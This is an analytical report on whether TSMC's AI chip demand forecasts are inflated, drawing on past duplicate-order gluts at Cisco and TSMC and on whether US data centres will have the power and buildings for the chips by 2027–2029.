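Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck studied how duplicate orders could cause such a loss, in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*. In their model, a manufacturer sells through two distributors. If both are out of stock, a customer orders from each, then cancels one order when the other arrives. A manufacturer that doesn't know this counts the duplicates as real demand and takes the cancellations as a sign that customers won't wait, and both mistakes make more capacity seem necessary.

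Under stable conditions the manufacturer eventually builds too much capacity, though it can still build too little in the short run. In one example it had 20% more capacity than it should have, according to MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. Plambeck told the magazine that the model was "not very realistic" and meant to teach a lesson, so the 20% is not an estimate for Cisco.

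Armony and Plambeck conclude that the economic downturn was not the only cause of Cisco's write-off. The downturn must have caused a good part of it, though, because duplicate orders alone would not explain a long fall in sales. A customer who cancels a duplicate order still buys the equipment once. Cisco's sales were $4.4 billion in the three months to October 2001, 32% less than a year earlier. Customers may have been using up spare stock for some of that time, but many had also stopped expanding or run out of money. Cisco had lent money to some of them, and $475 million of its loans to service providers were outstanding at the end of 2000.

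Cisco's competitors and suppliers made similar mistakes. CFO magazine reported that Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase all announced large write-downs of unsaleable inventory in the first half of 2001. They had planned for growth in the same networks.

### The chip shortage of 2021 and the glut of 2023

TSMC received inflated orders during the pandemic, when carmakers and electronics companies around the world ran short of chips. In March 2021 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "uncertainties led to double booking, but actual capacity is larger than demand", according to Bloomberg's *US-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021). He blamed tensions between the United States and China, which had led some companies to double their orders to secure stock. Others were trying to take over sales that China's Huawei had lost to American sanctions.

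Liu then asked his staff to study customers' data, according to a Taiwan News report on his interview with TIME. They found that more chips were going to customers than were leaving in finished products such as phones and games consoles. Liu concluded that people were "definitely accumulating chips who-knows-where in the supply chain". Verdict wrote that TSMC redirected chips to the customers that seemed to need them most, which made some of the others unhappy.

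TSMC kept expanding, and its capital spending peaked in 2022, just before its sales fell. The table shows how the shortage turned into a glut. Growth rates are based on figures in Taiwan dollars, and the 2021 shipments are calculated from 2022 growth.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped (12-inch equivalent) | About 14.2 million | 15.3 million | 12.0 million |
| Sales growth | 18.5% | 42.6% | −4.5% |
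| Net profit growth | 15.2% | 70.4% | −17.5% |
| N7 and newer processes, share of wafer revenue | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| Capital spending | About $30 billion | About $36 billion | About $30 billion |

TSMC's wafer shipments fell by 21%, from 15.3 million in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). The report gives no figure for fab utilisation, the share of capacity that is producing wafers, but shipments set a rough limit. Unless TSMC had closed fabs, it could still make at least 15.3 million wafers a year, so it used no more than about 79% of its capacity in 2023, and less if it had added any.

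TSMC's revenue fell by only 8.7% in US dollars, to $69 billion, because a growing share of its wafers used newer and more expensive processes. Its gross margin dropped 5.2 percentage points to 54.4%, which TSMC attributed mainly to lower utilisation and the cost of starting N3 production, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By the last quarter of 2023, TSMC had cut quarterly capital spending to $5.2 billion, an annual rate of about $21 billion.

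This hurt TSMC, but much less than Cisco was hurt when it had a net loss of about $1 billion in fiscal 2001. TSMC still earned a net profit of 38.8% of revenue. A company with margins that high can survive a lot of overbuilding, which is consistent with the newsvendor rule. Some of the spending also proved useful later, since N3, which was only starting up in 2023, was in short supply by 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the glut came from inflated orders. People had bought a lot of computers and other electronics during the pandemic and needed fewer afterwards, so chip sales would have weakened even without hoarding. But hoarding made the drop steeper, because customers with full warehouses could stop ordering for a while. TSMC had spotted the hoarding in 2021 and tried to work around it, but its shipments still fell by a fifth in 2023. They recovered to only 12.9 million wafers in 2024,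 about 15% below the 2022 peak, even though demand for AI chips was booming.

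## How did TSMC judge AI demand before it sent a team?

Until recently, TSMC estimated demand by talking to the chip designers that place its orders and doing its own research. During the AI boom it also began questioning the cloud providers that buy the finished chips, and in October 2026 it sent a team to check on American data centres. In the year before that, Wei's answers to analysts became more specific about how TSMC tested its customers' forecasts, while the company's planned spending grew by about half.

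### The planning system

TSMC estimates demand in two ways. For the bottom-up estimate, it adds up the wafers needed for each customer's planned products. For the top-down estimate, it starts with the whole market, such as the amount of AI computing the world will buy, and works down to the part TSMC would make. Teams from several departments take part, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Wei said on that call that working with more than 500 customers probably gave TSMC the deepest and widest view in the industry.

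He did not explain the calculations, but a simplified example shows how to check one estimate against the other. On the same call, an analyst put that year's spending on AI infrastructure at about $600 billion, and Wei said customers expected to invest about $50 billion per gigawatt of data centre. At that price, $600 billion pays for 12 gigawatts. If each accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 12 gigawatts can run 6 million accelerators. If each accelerator contains two large processor chips and each wafer yields 60 good chips, TSMC would need to make 200,000 wafers.

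Now suppose the designers' product plans add up to 300,000 wafers. The extra 100,000 could be order inflation, or the designers could know about data centres that the market estimate left out. TSMC has to find out which is true before it builds anything.

The bottom-up estimate can count the same data centre twice, because rival designers may both expect to supply it. TSMC also doesn't always know where its chips end up. On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei said the company could not tell processors for AI servers from those for ordinary servers, so it left both out of its AI revenue figures.

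The top-down estimate avoids that kind of double counting, but it depends heavily on the growth rate TSMC assumes. It also may not be very independent, since Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC's AI growth forecast was in line with its major customers' views. If TSMC and its customers are all too optimistic about AI, comparing their forecasts won't reveal the mistake.

TSMC learns from cloud providers what the chips are for, which a chip designer may know only second-hand. But each provider knows only its own plans, so it can't tell TSMC whether a competitor is counting on the same AI company's business.

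### October 2025: asking the cloud providers

In October 2025, UBS analyst Sunny Lin asked how TSMC was controlling its risks, given that AI demand was growing faster than demand for phones and PCs had, and might be harder to forecast. Wei agreed that accurate forecasting was very hard so early in AI's development. He said the big difference from earlier expansions was that TSMC now talked to its customers' customers about how they used AI in products such as search engines and social media. TSMC then made its own judgement about how much that use would grow.

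Wei's main evidence of real demand was the growth, which he called exponential, in the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs pointed out that the number of tokens was growing much faster than TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow, and asked how chip supply could keep up. Wei replied that each new generation of chips could process many more tokens.

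This is a reasonable answer, but it also means token counts are a poor guide to how many wafers the world needs. If AI use grows tenfold while each chip becomes five times as productive, data centres need only twice as many chips.

Electricity came up only as a measure of data centre size, and nobody asked whether enough of it would be available. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked how much TSMC would earn from one gigawatt of AI data centre. Wei put the total investment at $50 billion but did not give TSMC's share.

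TSMC was still fairly cautious about spending. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts that a company of its size was unlikely to raise capital spending suddenly in any one year. Three months later TSMC announced an increase in capital spending of 27% to 37% for 2026.

### January 2026: Wei's own doubts

On TSMC's January call, the size of that increase led Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan to ask about fears of an AI bubble. Wei took this as a question about whether AI demand was real, and said he was "also very nervous about it". He said that investing more than $50 billion without enough care would be a big disaster for TSMC, so he had spent much of the previous three or four months talking to customers and to "all" of the cloud providers.

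The cloud providers showed Wei evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and improving their financial returns. One of the largest said that AI had helped its social media software attract more users. Wei also checked the providers' finances and concluded that they were "very rich", richer than TSMC. He added that TSMC's own use of AI had raised productivity in its fabs by 1% or 2%.

The providers' wealth is the easiest part to verify, because the largest of them publish accounts. Their returns are much harder to judge, because Wei gave no figures and the providers chose what to show him. A social media company can gain users through AI and still spend more on chips than those users are worth. TSMC's own experience is evidence that AI is useful in a factory, but it doesn't show how many accelerators the world should buy.

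Wei was less sure how long the boom would last. Hariharan had noted that it had already outlasted a typical chip cycle. Asked whether the industry could have several good years in a row, Wei said he did not know, although AI demand looked "endless" to him.

Laura Chen, the Citigroup analyst who would ask a similar question in October, then asked how TSMC took data centre electricity into account. Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, which TSMC needs for its own expansion. He had asked a cloud provider the same question. The provider said it had started planning its power five or six years earlier. It told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and asked him not to pay attention to anything else.

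The cloud provider may have been right about its own sites, but it had a stake in the advice it gave. If TSMC built too many fabs, the provider would get plenty of chips, while TSMC would pay for the idle machines.

Wei only partly followed the advice. He said that TSMC had also looked at power supply around the world, especially in the United States, and at the supply of turbines, nuclear power, server racks and cooling systems, and that everything was fine so far. Later in the call he said that the United States still had abundant power and that the limit was the supply of TSMC's wafers.

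He didn't explain how TSMC had looked into any of this. Studying the supply of turbines and racks can show whether the industry as a whole is likely to get enough equipment, but not whether a particular site will have a grid connection when its AI chips arrive.

Lu asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's AI forecast would supply. Wei did not give a number and said he was more interested in how much TSMC could earn from each gigawatt. Without the gigawatt figure, outsiders can't compare TSMC's forecast with estimates of the power that data centres will have.

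### April and June 2026: more demand, little new evidence

By April, Wei was describing AI demand as extremely robust. He said TSMC had double-checked with its customers and the cloud providers, who gave it a very positive outlook. He also argued that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which uses more tokens. Unlike in January, he did not describe any new evidence from the buyers. When Lu asked whether TSMC used token growth in its AI forecast, Wei didn't say.

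Huang spoke at some length about Taiwan's energy supply on the April call. Trouble in the Middle East had raised concerns about the gas that Taiwan imports to generate electricity. No one mentioned the power supply of American data centres, even though TSMC announced on the same call that it would build more N3 capacity for AI.

Wei talked about the shortage again at TSMC's annual meeting in June, saying the company was trying not to become the bottleneck and calling that year's growth "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He had used the same word about AI demand in October 2025, before TSMC raised its forecasts.

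### July 2026: honest forecasts that don't add up

On TSMC's July call, Hariharan asked how TSMC decided what to build and how it allowed for data centre delays and power shortages. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to use its judgement when it adds up their forecasts. He admitted that its judgement might be wrong.

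For example, three designers might expect to win 50%, 40% and 30% of the accelerator market. Each forecast could be reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 120%. If TSMC built enough to satisfy all three, a sixth of that capacity would have no buyer, even if the designers were right about the size of the market.

Deposits and binding orders discourage chip designers from ordering more than they expect to need, but they do much less to restrain a designer that sincerely expects to beat its competitors. TSMC has to decide whose forecast to cut, and may not know for years whether it chose correctly.

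Wei then said TSMC was checking the data centres' progress, buildings, location, demand and racks to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. He said this three months before he announced the team. He did not mention power in this answer, although Hariharan had asked about it.

Wei also seemed to change his position on competitors. In April he said that TSMC planned its capacity to meet customers' demand and not because of its competitors. In July he said that it always considered the competition. TSMC might build more than its demand forecast justifies in order to keep customers away from Samsung and Intel, so a large building programme is not a pure measure of how much demand it expects.

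Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for N3 and newer processes was 30% to 50% higher than TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei said the gap was very big but gave no number. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then. A dip could still be expensive for TSMC if it came as the new fabs opened.

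### How the forecasts moved

The table shows what TSMC told analysts on each call. AI accelerator growth is the average annual rate from 2024 to 2029, and revenue growth is in US dollars.

| Call | AI accelerator revenue growth | Company revenue growth in 2026 | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A little better than the mid-forties % | No figure yet | No figure yet ($40–42 billion in 2025) |
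| January 2026 | Mid-to-high fifties % | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April 2026 | Towards the higher fifties % | Above 30% | Towards the high end of $52–56 billion |
| July 2026 | No figure, but stronger than before | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October 2026 | No new figure reported | About 44% | $60–64 billion |

The January change to the AI forecast raised TSMC's forecast for accelerator revenue in 2029 by about half, because growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 over five years, while growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5. TSMC made the change after the months in which Wei was visiting or calling the cloud providers, so their answers probably influenced it a lot.

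By July, Wei would not give a growth rate. He said it was "stronger and stronger and stronger" and that TSMC did not know how to answer because the number kept increasing. Outsiders therefore have no current figure to compare with the growth of data centres.

TSMC's forecast for its total revenue is also out of date. In January it expected average growth of about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, which would roughly triple its revenue. But revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, and the 44% growth that Zhang and Monica Chen both report for 2026 would bring it to nearly double its 2024 level. To match the January forecast, growth would then have to slow to about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029. TSMC is unlikely to expect that, given how much it is spending on new fabs.

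The rise in the 2026 revenue forecast is weaker evidence of demand than it seems. Growth of 30% would have taken revenue from $122 billion to about $159 billion, and growth of 44% takes it to about $176 billion. But when customers want more wafers than TSMC can make, its sales depend mainly on how many it can produce and what it charges. Much of the extra $17 billion probably came from producing more at existing fabs and selling more of the expensive wafers. TSMC's sales also grew rapidly in 2022, then fell in 2023.

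Capital spending shows more directly what TSMC expects, because it is paying now for output it will sell years later. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and the middle of its range for 2026, $62 billion, is about double the 2024 figure. Its capacity will grow by less than that. In July, Wei told Felix Pan of KGI Securities that the budget had risen mainly because of demand, and secondly because machines had become more expensive. Huang had said in January that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity.

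TSMC has avoided giving a spending figure for the years after 2026. In 2021 it announced a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, even though its shipments fell by a fifth in 2023. Analysts asked for a similar three-year figure in January, April and July 2026. Huang said only that spending over the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three. TSMC will spend about 60% of that amount in 2026 alone, so it could cut spending sharply in 2027 and 2028 and still keep the promise.

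### What was new in October 2026

TSMC was already looking at whether data centres would be ready before October 2026. Wei said in January that it was looking at power, racks and cooling, and in July that it was checking the progress of the buildings. The new information in October was that TSMC had sent its own team to the United States to check construction and power supply.

Wei did not mention a visit to a data centre on any of the four earlier calls, but TSMC may have made one. When he said in July that TSMC was checking buildings and racks, he could have meant that its staff were going to see them, or that they were asking cloud providers and equipment suppliers for progress reports.

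In January, the only specific evidence Wei offered on electricity was the account of a cloud provider that wanted more chips, and so had a reason to play down delays. The team gave TSMC a way to test what it had heard about power using its own staff, who don't have that reason, although they may still depend on the cloud providers for access and documents.

Wei discussed data centre readiness in January and July only because analysts asked about it, but in October he included it in his prepared statement. In Zhang's translation, he says TSMC had "further" sent a team, which suggests that the trip extended the checks he described in July.

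## Will US data centres have the buildings and power to run the chips?

TSMC's team found the cloud providers well prepared, but TSMC published no figures, so outsiders have to compare the chips on order with the sites under construction for themselves. Based on published estimates, US sites could power most of the accelerators arriving in 2026. The balance looks tighter for 2027 and 2028, and some very large sites will probably open a year or more late.

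### How many chips one gigawatt can run

This formula gives the number of accelerators a site can support:

Chips supported = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per rack) × chips per rack

A rack is a cabinet of servers. The overhead factor is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Most of the other electricity runs the cooling.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 140 kilowatts. For the overhead factor, Oracle's planned campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a useful guide. It will have a computing load of 902 megawatts and a total load of 1.3 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), which makes the factor about 1.44. One gigawatt, or 1,000,000 kilowatts, then supports:

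1,000,000 ÷ (1.44 × 140) × 72 ≈ 357,000 GPUs

A factor of 1.44 is high compared with efficient new data centres, which average about 1.2 over a year. Using 1.2 would raise the total to about 429,000. But the owner has to secure enough power for the hottest afternoon, when cooling uses the most electricity, so the higher factor is safer for planning. Both totals are slightly too high because storage and networking equipment outside these racks also needs electricity. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, draws more power per rack, so a gigawatt will run fewer Vera Rubin racks.

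### From spending to gigawatts

Chip designers don't publish complete shipment figures, but their customers' spending gives a rough estimate. The investment bank Jefferies projected that the largest cloud providers would spend $770 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. On TSMC's October 2025 call, Wei gave a price of about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $770 billion pays for about 15 gigawatts, or 5.5 million GPUs with the higher overhead factor.

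If shipments grew by 57% in 2027, in line with the accelerator forecast TSMC gave in January, the new chips would number about 8.6 million and need 24 gigawatts.

Both results are probably too high for the United States, because the $770 billion also pays for ordinary servers, land, data centres abroad and equipment for later years. If three-quarters of it went into American AI sites, the need would be about 12 gigawatts in 2026 and 18 in 2027. The three-quarters share is an assumption, and the $770 billion leaves out spending by AI companies and smaller providers that build for themselves. If a gigawatt cost $40 billion, the same $770 billion would pay for 19 gigawatts instead of 15.

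### Have builders started only half the data centres due in 2026?

In its October story about TSMC's team, ServerNews repeated a claim from its own June story that builders had started only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. The June story summarised an article in The Register about a research note from Jefferies.

Jefferies calculated that developers had promised to have 160 gigawatts operating by 2032. Of the 24 gigawatts due in 2026, only 12 were under construction. For 2027 and 2028, developers had not begun substantial work on as much as 80% of the planned capacity. Because these figures measure gigawatts rather than the number of data centres, a few giant projects that are still only plans could account for much of the half not under construction for 2026.

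Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (2026). A large project that had not begun by June therefore had almost no chance of opening in 2026. But Jefferies also estimated that only 8.9 gigawatts opened in 2025. If developers finished the 12 gigawatts they were building, they would open about a third more than in 2025, though only half of what they had promised.

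Jefferies warned that developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. It thought signed contracts, permits and financing were better guides to what would be built than announced capacity. ServerNews reports that Jefferies considered 15 to 20 gigawatts a year realistic, and 40 gigawatts a year in 2027 and 2028 almost a fantasy.

A similar claim had circulated in April, based on data from the research company Sightline Climate, which estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would open late or not at all. The table shows how much the counts differ.

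| Estimate | Due in 2026 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, as TechSpot reported it | At least 16 GW in 140 projects | About 5 GW |
| Sightline, as Futurism reported it from Bloomberg | 12 GW | About a third |
| Jefferies, June | 24 GW | 12 GW |

Jefferies found more than twice as much construction as Sightline did, a difference that the headline figure of "half" hides. Two months of building can't explain it, so the two must have counted different projects.

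The research firm SemiAnalysis criticised the April version in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline mostly tracked large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Using satellite images, it found that the two largest cloud providers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, not counting capacity they rent from developers.

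One of their examples shows how a count of announcements goes wrong. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, but planned to open only 50 megawatts of it in 2026. Some public estimates list all 1.2 gigawatts for that year. Even if Cloudburst met its schedule exactly, those estimates would show 96% of the project as late. (SemiAnalysis expects the first 50 megawatts to be late too.)

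SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It points out that its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months for sites that cloud providers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones, but a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. Still, its basic objection to counting announcements is sound, and Jefferies largely shares it.

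The missing half matters to TSMC only if someone had ordered AI chips for it. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that most cancelled projects had not even ordered transformers or signed a grid agreement. A developer with no power and no tenant is very unlikely to have bought AI chips.

### Other measures of supply

Later estimates also suggest that developers will build much less than they have announced. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reported in October that the 35% estimate drew on thousands of planned facilities. If that share applied to the 160 gigawatts in Jefferies' total, 56 gigawatts would open by 2032, which is less than four years of building at Jefferies' realistic rate. Unless building slows sharply, either the 35% estimate is too low or Jefferies' rate is too high, or both.

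Building had not slowed by the end of 2026. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* counted $160 billion of US projects due to start construction in the fourth quarter, though some of those will also be delayed.

Grid applications are an even worse guide than announcements. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, over 87% of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of the data centre requests as phantom demand. Meeting the remaining data centre requests, nearly 50 gigawatts, would still raise the state's peak by more than half.

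The US government's main projection of data centre electricity use is lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 in 2028. Average demand would therefore grow by about 3 to 9 gigawatts a year. Data centres rarely draw their full capacity, so capacity would have to grow by more than that. The projection also predates most of the current building programme.

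The next table compares the need for power with what builders might supply. Not all of the new supply will go to AI.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed if all the spending buys US AI capacity | 15 GW | 24 GW |
| Power needed if three-quarters of it does | 12 GW | 18 GW |
| Capacity likely to open, based on Jefferies | 12–20 GW | 15–20 GW |

In 2026, US data centre capacity roughly matches what the chips need. In 2027, the estimates range from a small surplus of capacity to a shortfall of 9 gigawatts, though the shortfall is at most 3 gigawatts under the three-quarters assumption. These estimates are too rough to settle whether TSMC's customers have ordered too many chips, but they do not support the idea that half of the chips will have no data centre to run in.

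### What delays a site

The table gives typical waits, mainly from Jefferies and from Knuhtsen and colleagues. A developer can work on several steps at once, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of the waits listed.

| Obstacle | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid studies and connection | Up to seven years, or seven to ten in several cities |
| Transformers and switchgear | Over a year for most critical items |
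| Gas turbines | Several years |
| Labour, installation and testing | A few extra months |
| Permits and local opposition | Months, or over a year if a review starts again |

Before a large site can connect to the grid, the utility has to study whether the site's full demand could overload lines or make the voltage drop, and what new lines and substations would prevent that. Each application affects the ones behind it, so the utility may have to redo its studies when a speculative project drops out. Texas now makes applicants pay at least $100,000 for a study and prove that they control the land, which has slowed speculative applications. The US Department of Energy has told the federal regulator to write rules for connecting large users faster.

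Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear cuts off faulty circuits. One missing part can hold up a whole transformer, and suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for the bushings of a device that adjusts the voltage. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold three to four years of output from their main equipment lines. New factories will be slow to add supply. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

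Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in these queues. If one cancels, the manufacturer gives the place to the next buyer, so cancelling one data centre can speed up another. Counting cancellations therefore overstates how much capacity the country loses.

Even a fast builder can lose months at the end of a project. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of the year, with the first 50 megawatts by September. The outer building went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. By mid-December only about 25 megawatts had power. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50-megawatt building took 10 or 11 months, which was still very fast for the industry.

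Skilled workers are scarce too. Jefferies lists labour among the main causes of delay, and companies building in Abilene, Texas, have had to pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Prefabricated sections reduce the skilled work needed there.

Evidence on local opposition is more mixed. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills to pause new data centres. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition mostly stops early proposals that would not have opened in 2026. By August, though, the property company CBRE listed local approvals, power and fibre as constraints (Vincent, 2026). Proposals that fail now would mostly have opened in 2028 or later, when TSMC will need buyers for the chips from its new fabs.

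### The dispute over Oracle's Wisconsin site

In October 2026, the buildings at Oracle's Port Washington campus, Project Lighthouse, were half finished, but the project had no permission for the power lines it needs. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus for Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Oracle had promised its customers capacity there in the second half of 2027.

American Transmission Company (ATC) can't start work on the lines until the state regulator, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, approves them. ATC's first application covered roughly 96 to 123 miles of line and up to five new substations, according to a commission notice (2026). Tom Content of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, says Wisconsin's largest electricity customer now uses less than 100 megawatts, while this campus could eventually peak at 3,500.

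The commission accepted ATC's application as complete in December 2025, which started the legal deadline for a decision. ATC then added or resubmitted 564 documents, some with new routes and temporary lines, Zhang reported on Wallstreetcn in October. The commissioners voted unanimously on 6 August 2026 to withdraw their acceptance, according to Tomich (2026), in *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*. Summer Strand, who chairs the commission, compared the vote to tossing the "nearly underwater" application "a life preserver", WTMJ (2026) reported. In other words, the commissioners thought a fresh start gave ATC a better chance than a ruling on the application as it stood.

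ATC filed a revised application in September, according to *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (Kiefer, 2026). The estimated cost had risen from $1.3–1.7 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion. About $1.1 billion of that is for equipment to keep the grid stable, which Oracle has agreed to pay for.

Aterio, a data centre research company, worked out three possible timetables.

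| Aterio's scenario | First power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Central | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Delayed | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The delayed scenario is the most convincing. The commission had until 19 October to decide whether the new application was complete. It then has 180 days to rule and can extend that by another 180, which Zhang notes it has done in every comparable case. Rulings on earlier lines of this type took 355 to 358 days, which would put a decision in October 2027. ATC must then give six months' notice before it builds, and it originally allowed about a year for construction, so the line would be finished in April 2029.

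The first connection would probably supply about 310 megawatts (Udinmwen, 2026, *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*). By the formula above, that would run about 110,000 GPUs, while the full campus could run about 464,000. The other 350,000 or so would have to wait for the rest of the power or go elsewhere. Even the first 110,000 could not start on the day the power arrives, because Oracle has to test the systems first. In its central scenario, Aterio expects the load to start rising only in early 2028.

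The companies involved are more optimistic. Scott Lauber, who heads We Energies' parent company, told investors shortly before the vote that the campus could open as soon as late 2027, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service (2026). The regional grid operator also reassigned a group of substations from a rival developer to ATC, which had argued that it could finish them before the campus opens in early 2028. That is five years ahead of the project's original deadline, Kiefer reports. The commission's approval is still required.

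On 2 October, We Energies and Oracle announced that Oracle would take some of the utility's costly electricity from the Point Beach nuclear plant (Conway, 2026, *We Energies agreement with Oracle expected to save customers approximately $300 million*). This could make the campus more popular with the utility's other customers, but the contract is of little use without a line to deliver the electricity. If Oracle truthfully told a visitor that it had secured power, the visitor could still misjudge the opening date by a year.

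Wisconsin has also tried to discourage inflated requests for power. In May the commission ordered data centres to pay a minimum transmission charge based on the electricity they expect to use, so that other customers don't pay for lines nobody needs, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). As with a binding chip order, a company that exaggerates has to pay for it. Oracle sued over a different part of the new rules, the financial guarantees, then dropped the case without explanation, according to Ziehm's *Port data center operator drops PSC lawsuit*.

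### Are chips already waiting for power?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that he was short of finished buildings close to power, not chips, and that he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. He gave no number, so it is unclear whether he meant a few weeks' deliveries or many months'.

Two or three months later, a cloud provider told Wei that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Both accounts could be true, because companies had planned their power supply at different times, and the same company can be short of buildings in one quarter and chips in the next.

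In other documented cases, buildings were late but chips were not necessarily left in storage. Core Scientific, which builds data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, planned to supply it with 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. Satellite images from October 2025 showed several buildings at its site in Denton, Texas, without any cooling units. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's new servers had delayed the work. CoreWeave may have put its chips elsewhere or taken delivery later.

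Companies have little reason to reveal how many accelerators they have in storage, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that there are few. But stored chips are very expensive. At $50 billion per gigawatt, each GPU accounts for about $140,000 of investment, including its share of the building. A buyer that expects a long delay will usually try to sell its chips, move them or postpone delivery before putting them in storage.

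### Ways round a late connection

A developer can generate electricity on site without waiting for the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that cloud providers and AI companies are increasingly doing so. But Oracle's other troubled campus, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, shows that a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection can still end up waiting for something else.

Project Jupiter originally planned two gas-fired power systems, each just under the pollution limit at which stricter rules apply. The state replied that one of them could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the limit of 250. The developers had not secured turbines either. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. The state had already refused in March to let the new pipeline for that gas cross state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a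 full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029, although in June Oracle was still promising customers a date in the first half of 2027. By October the project had declared force majeure, a legal claim that events outside its control had prevented it from meeting its obligations.

Where lines already exist, a data centre can sometimes connect before the utility has finished its upgrades if it agrees to cut its use, or run on batteries, during the few hours of extreme demand. Grids are built for those hours and have spare capacity for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users accepted cuts equal to 0.25% of their yearly consumption, or about 22 hours at full power. That is a theoretical national total. Flexible use would not help a site like Port Washington,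 where the lines to carry the full load don't exist.

Chips can also go to another site, and large cloud providers hold land in several places partly for this reason. Many developers have moved to Texas, where they announced 14 gigawatts of new capacity in the second quarter of 2026. But finished space is scarce. CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a similar figure for the continent.

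Customers took up a record 25 gigawatts in North America in the same six months, according to figures from the property company JLL reported in ServerNews' *ЦОД в Северной Америке освоили рекордные 25 ГВт* (2026). That is almost three times what Jefferies thinks opened in the United States in all of 2025, so most of it must be space that developers have not finished. A company with 350,000 spare GPUs would struggle to find a gigawatt of empty space for them. It could more easily spread them over many sites, or send some abroad if US export rules allow it.

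The last option is to replace older chips in buildings that already have power. A cloud provider with 10 gigawatts of accelerators that last five years would replace 2 gigawatts' worth each year. At the rate calculated above, it could install over 700,000 new GPUs a year without any new power connection. Power shortages make this more attractive, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

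Two things limit the replacement of old accelerators. Many older buildings use air cooling and can't take a 140-kilowatt rack without expensive changes. Owners are also reluctant to switch off old accelerators that still earn money while computing is scarce.

### How much chip demand is lost and how much comes later?

Most delays postpone demand for chips. The demand disappears only if the project is cancelled or its owner runs short of money, and the projects most likely to be cancelled have no chips on order.

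Delays also cause smaller permanent losses. A site that opens two years late loses two years of use, so its owner also buys the first replacement chips two years later. The owner will fill the site with the newest chips available, and so may never reorder 2027's accelerators, though TSMC will probably make the newer ones too.

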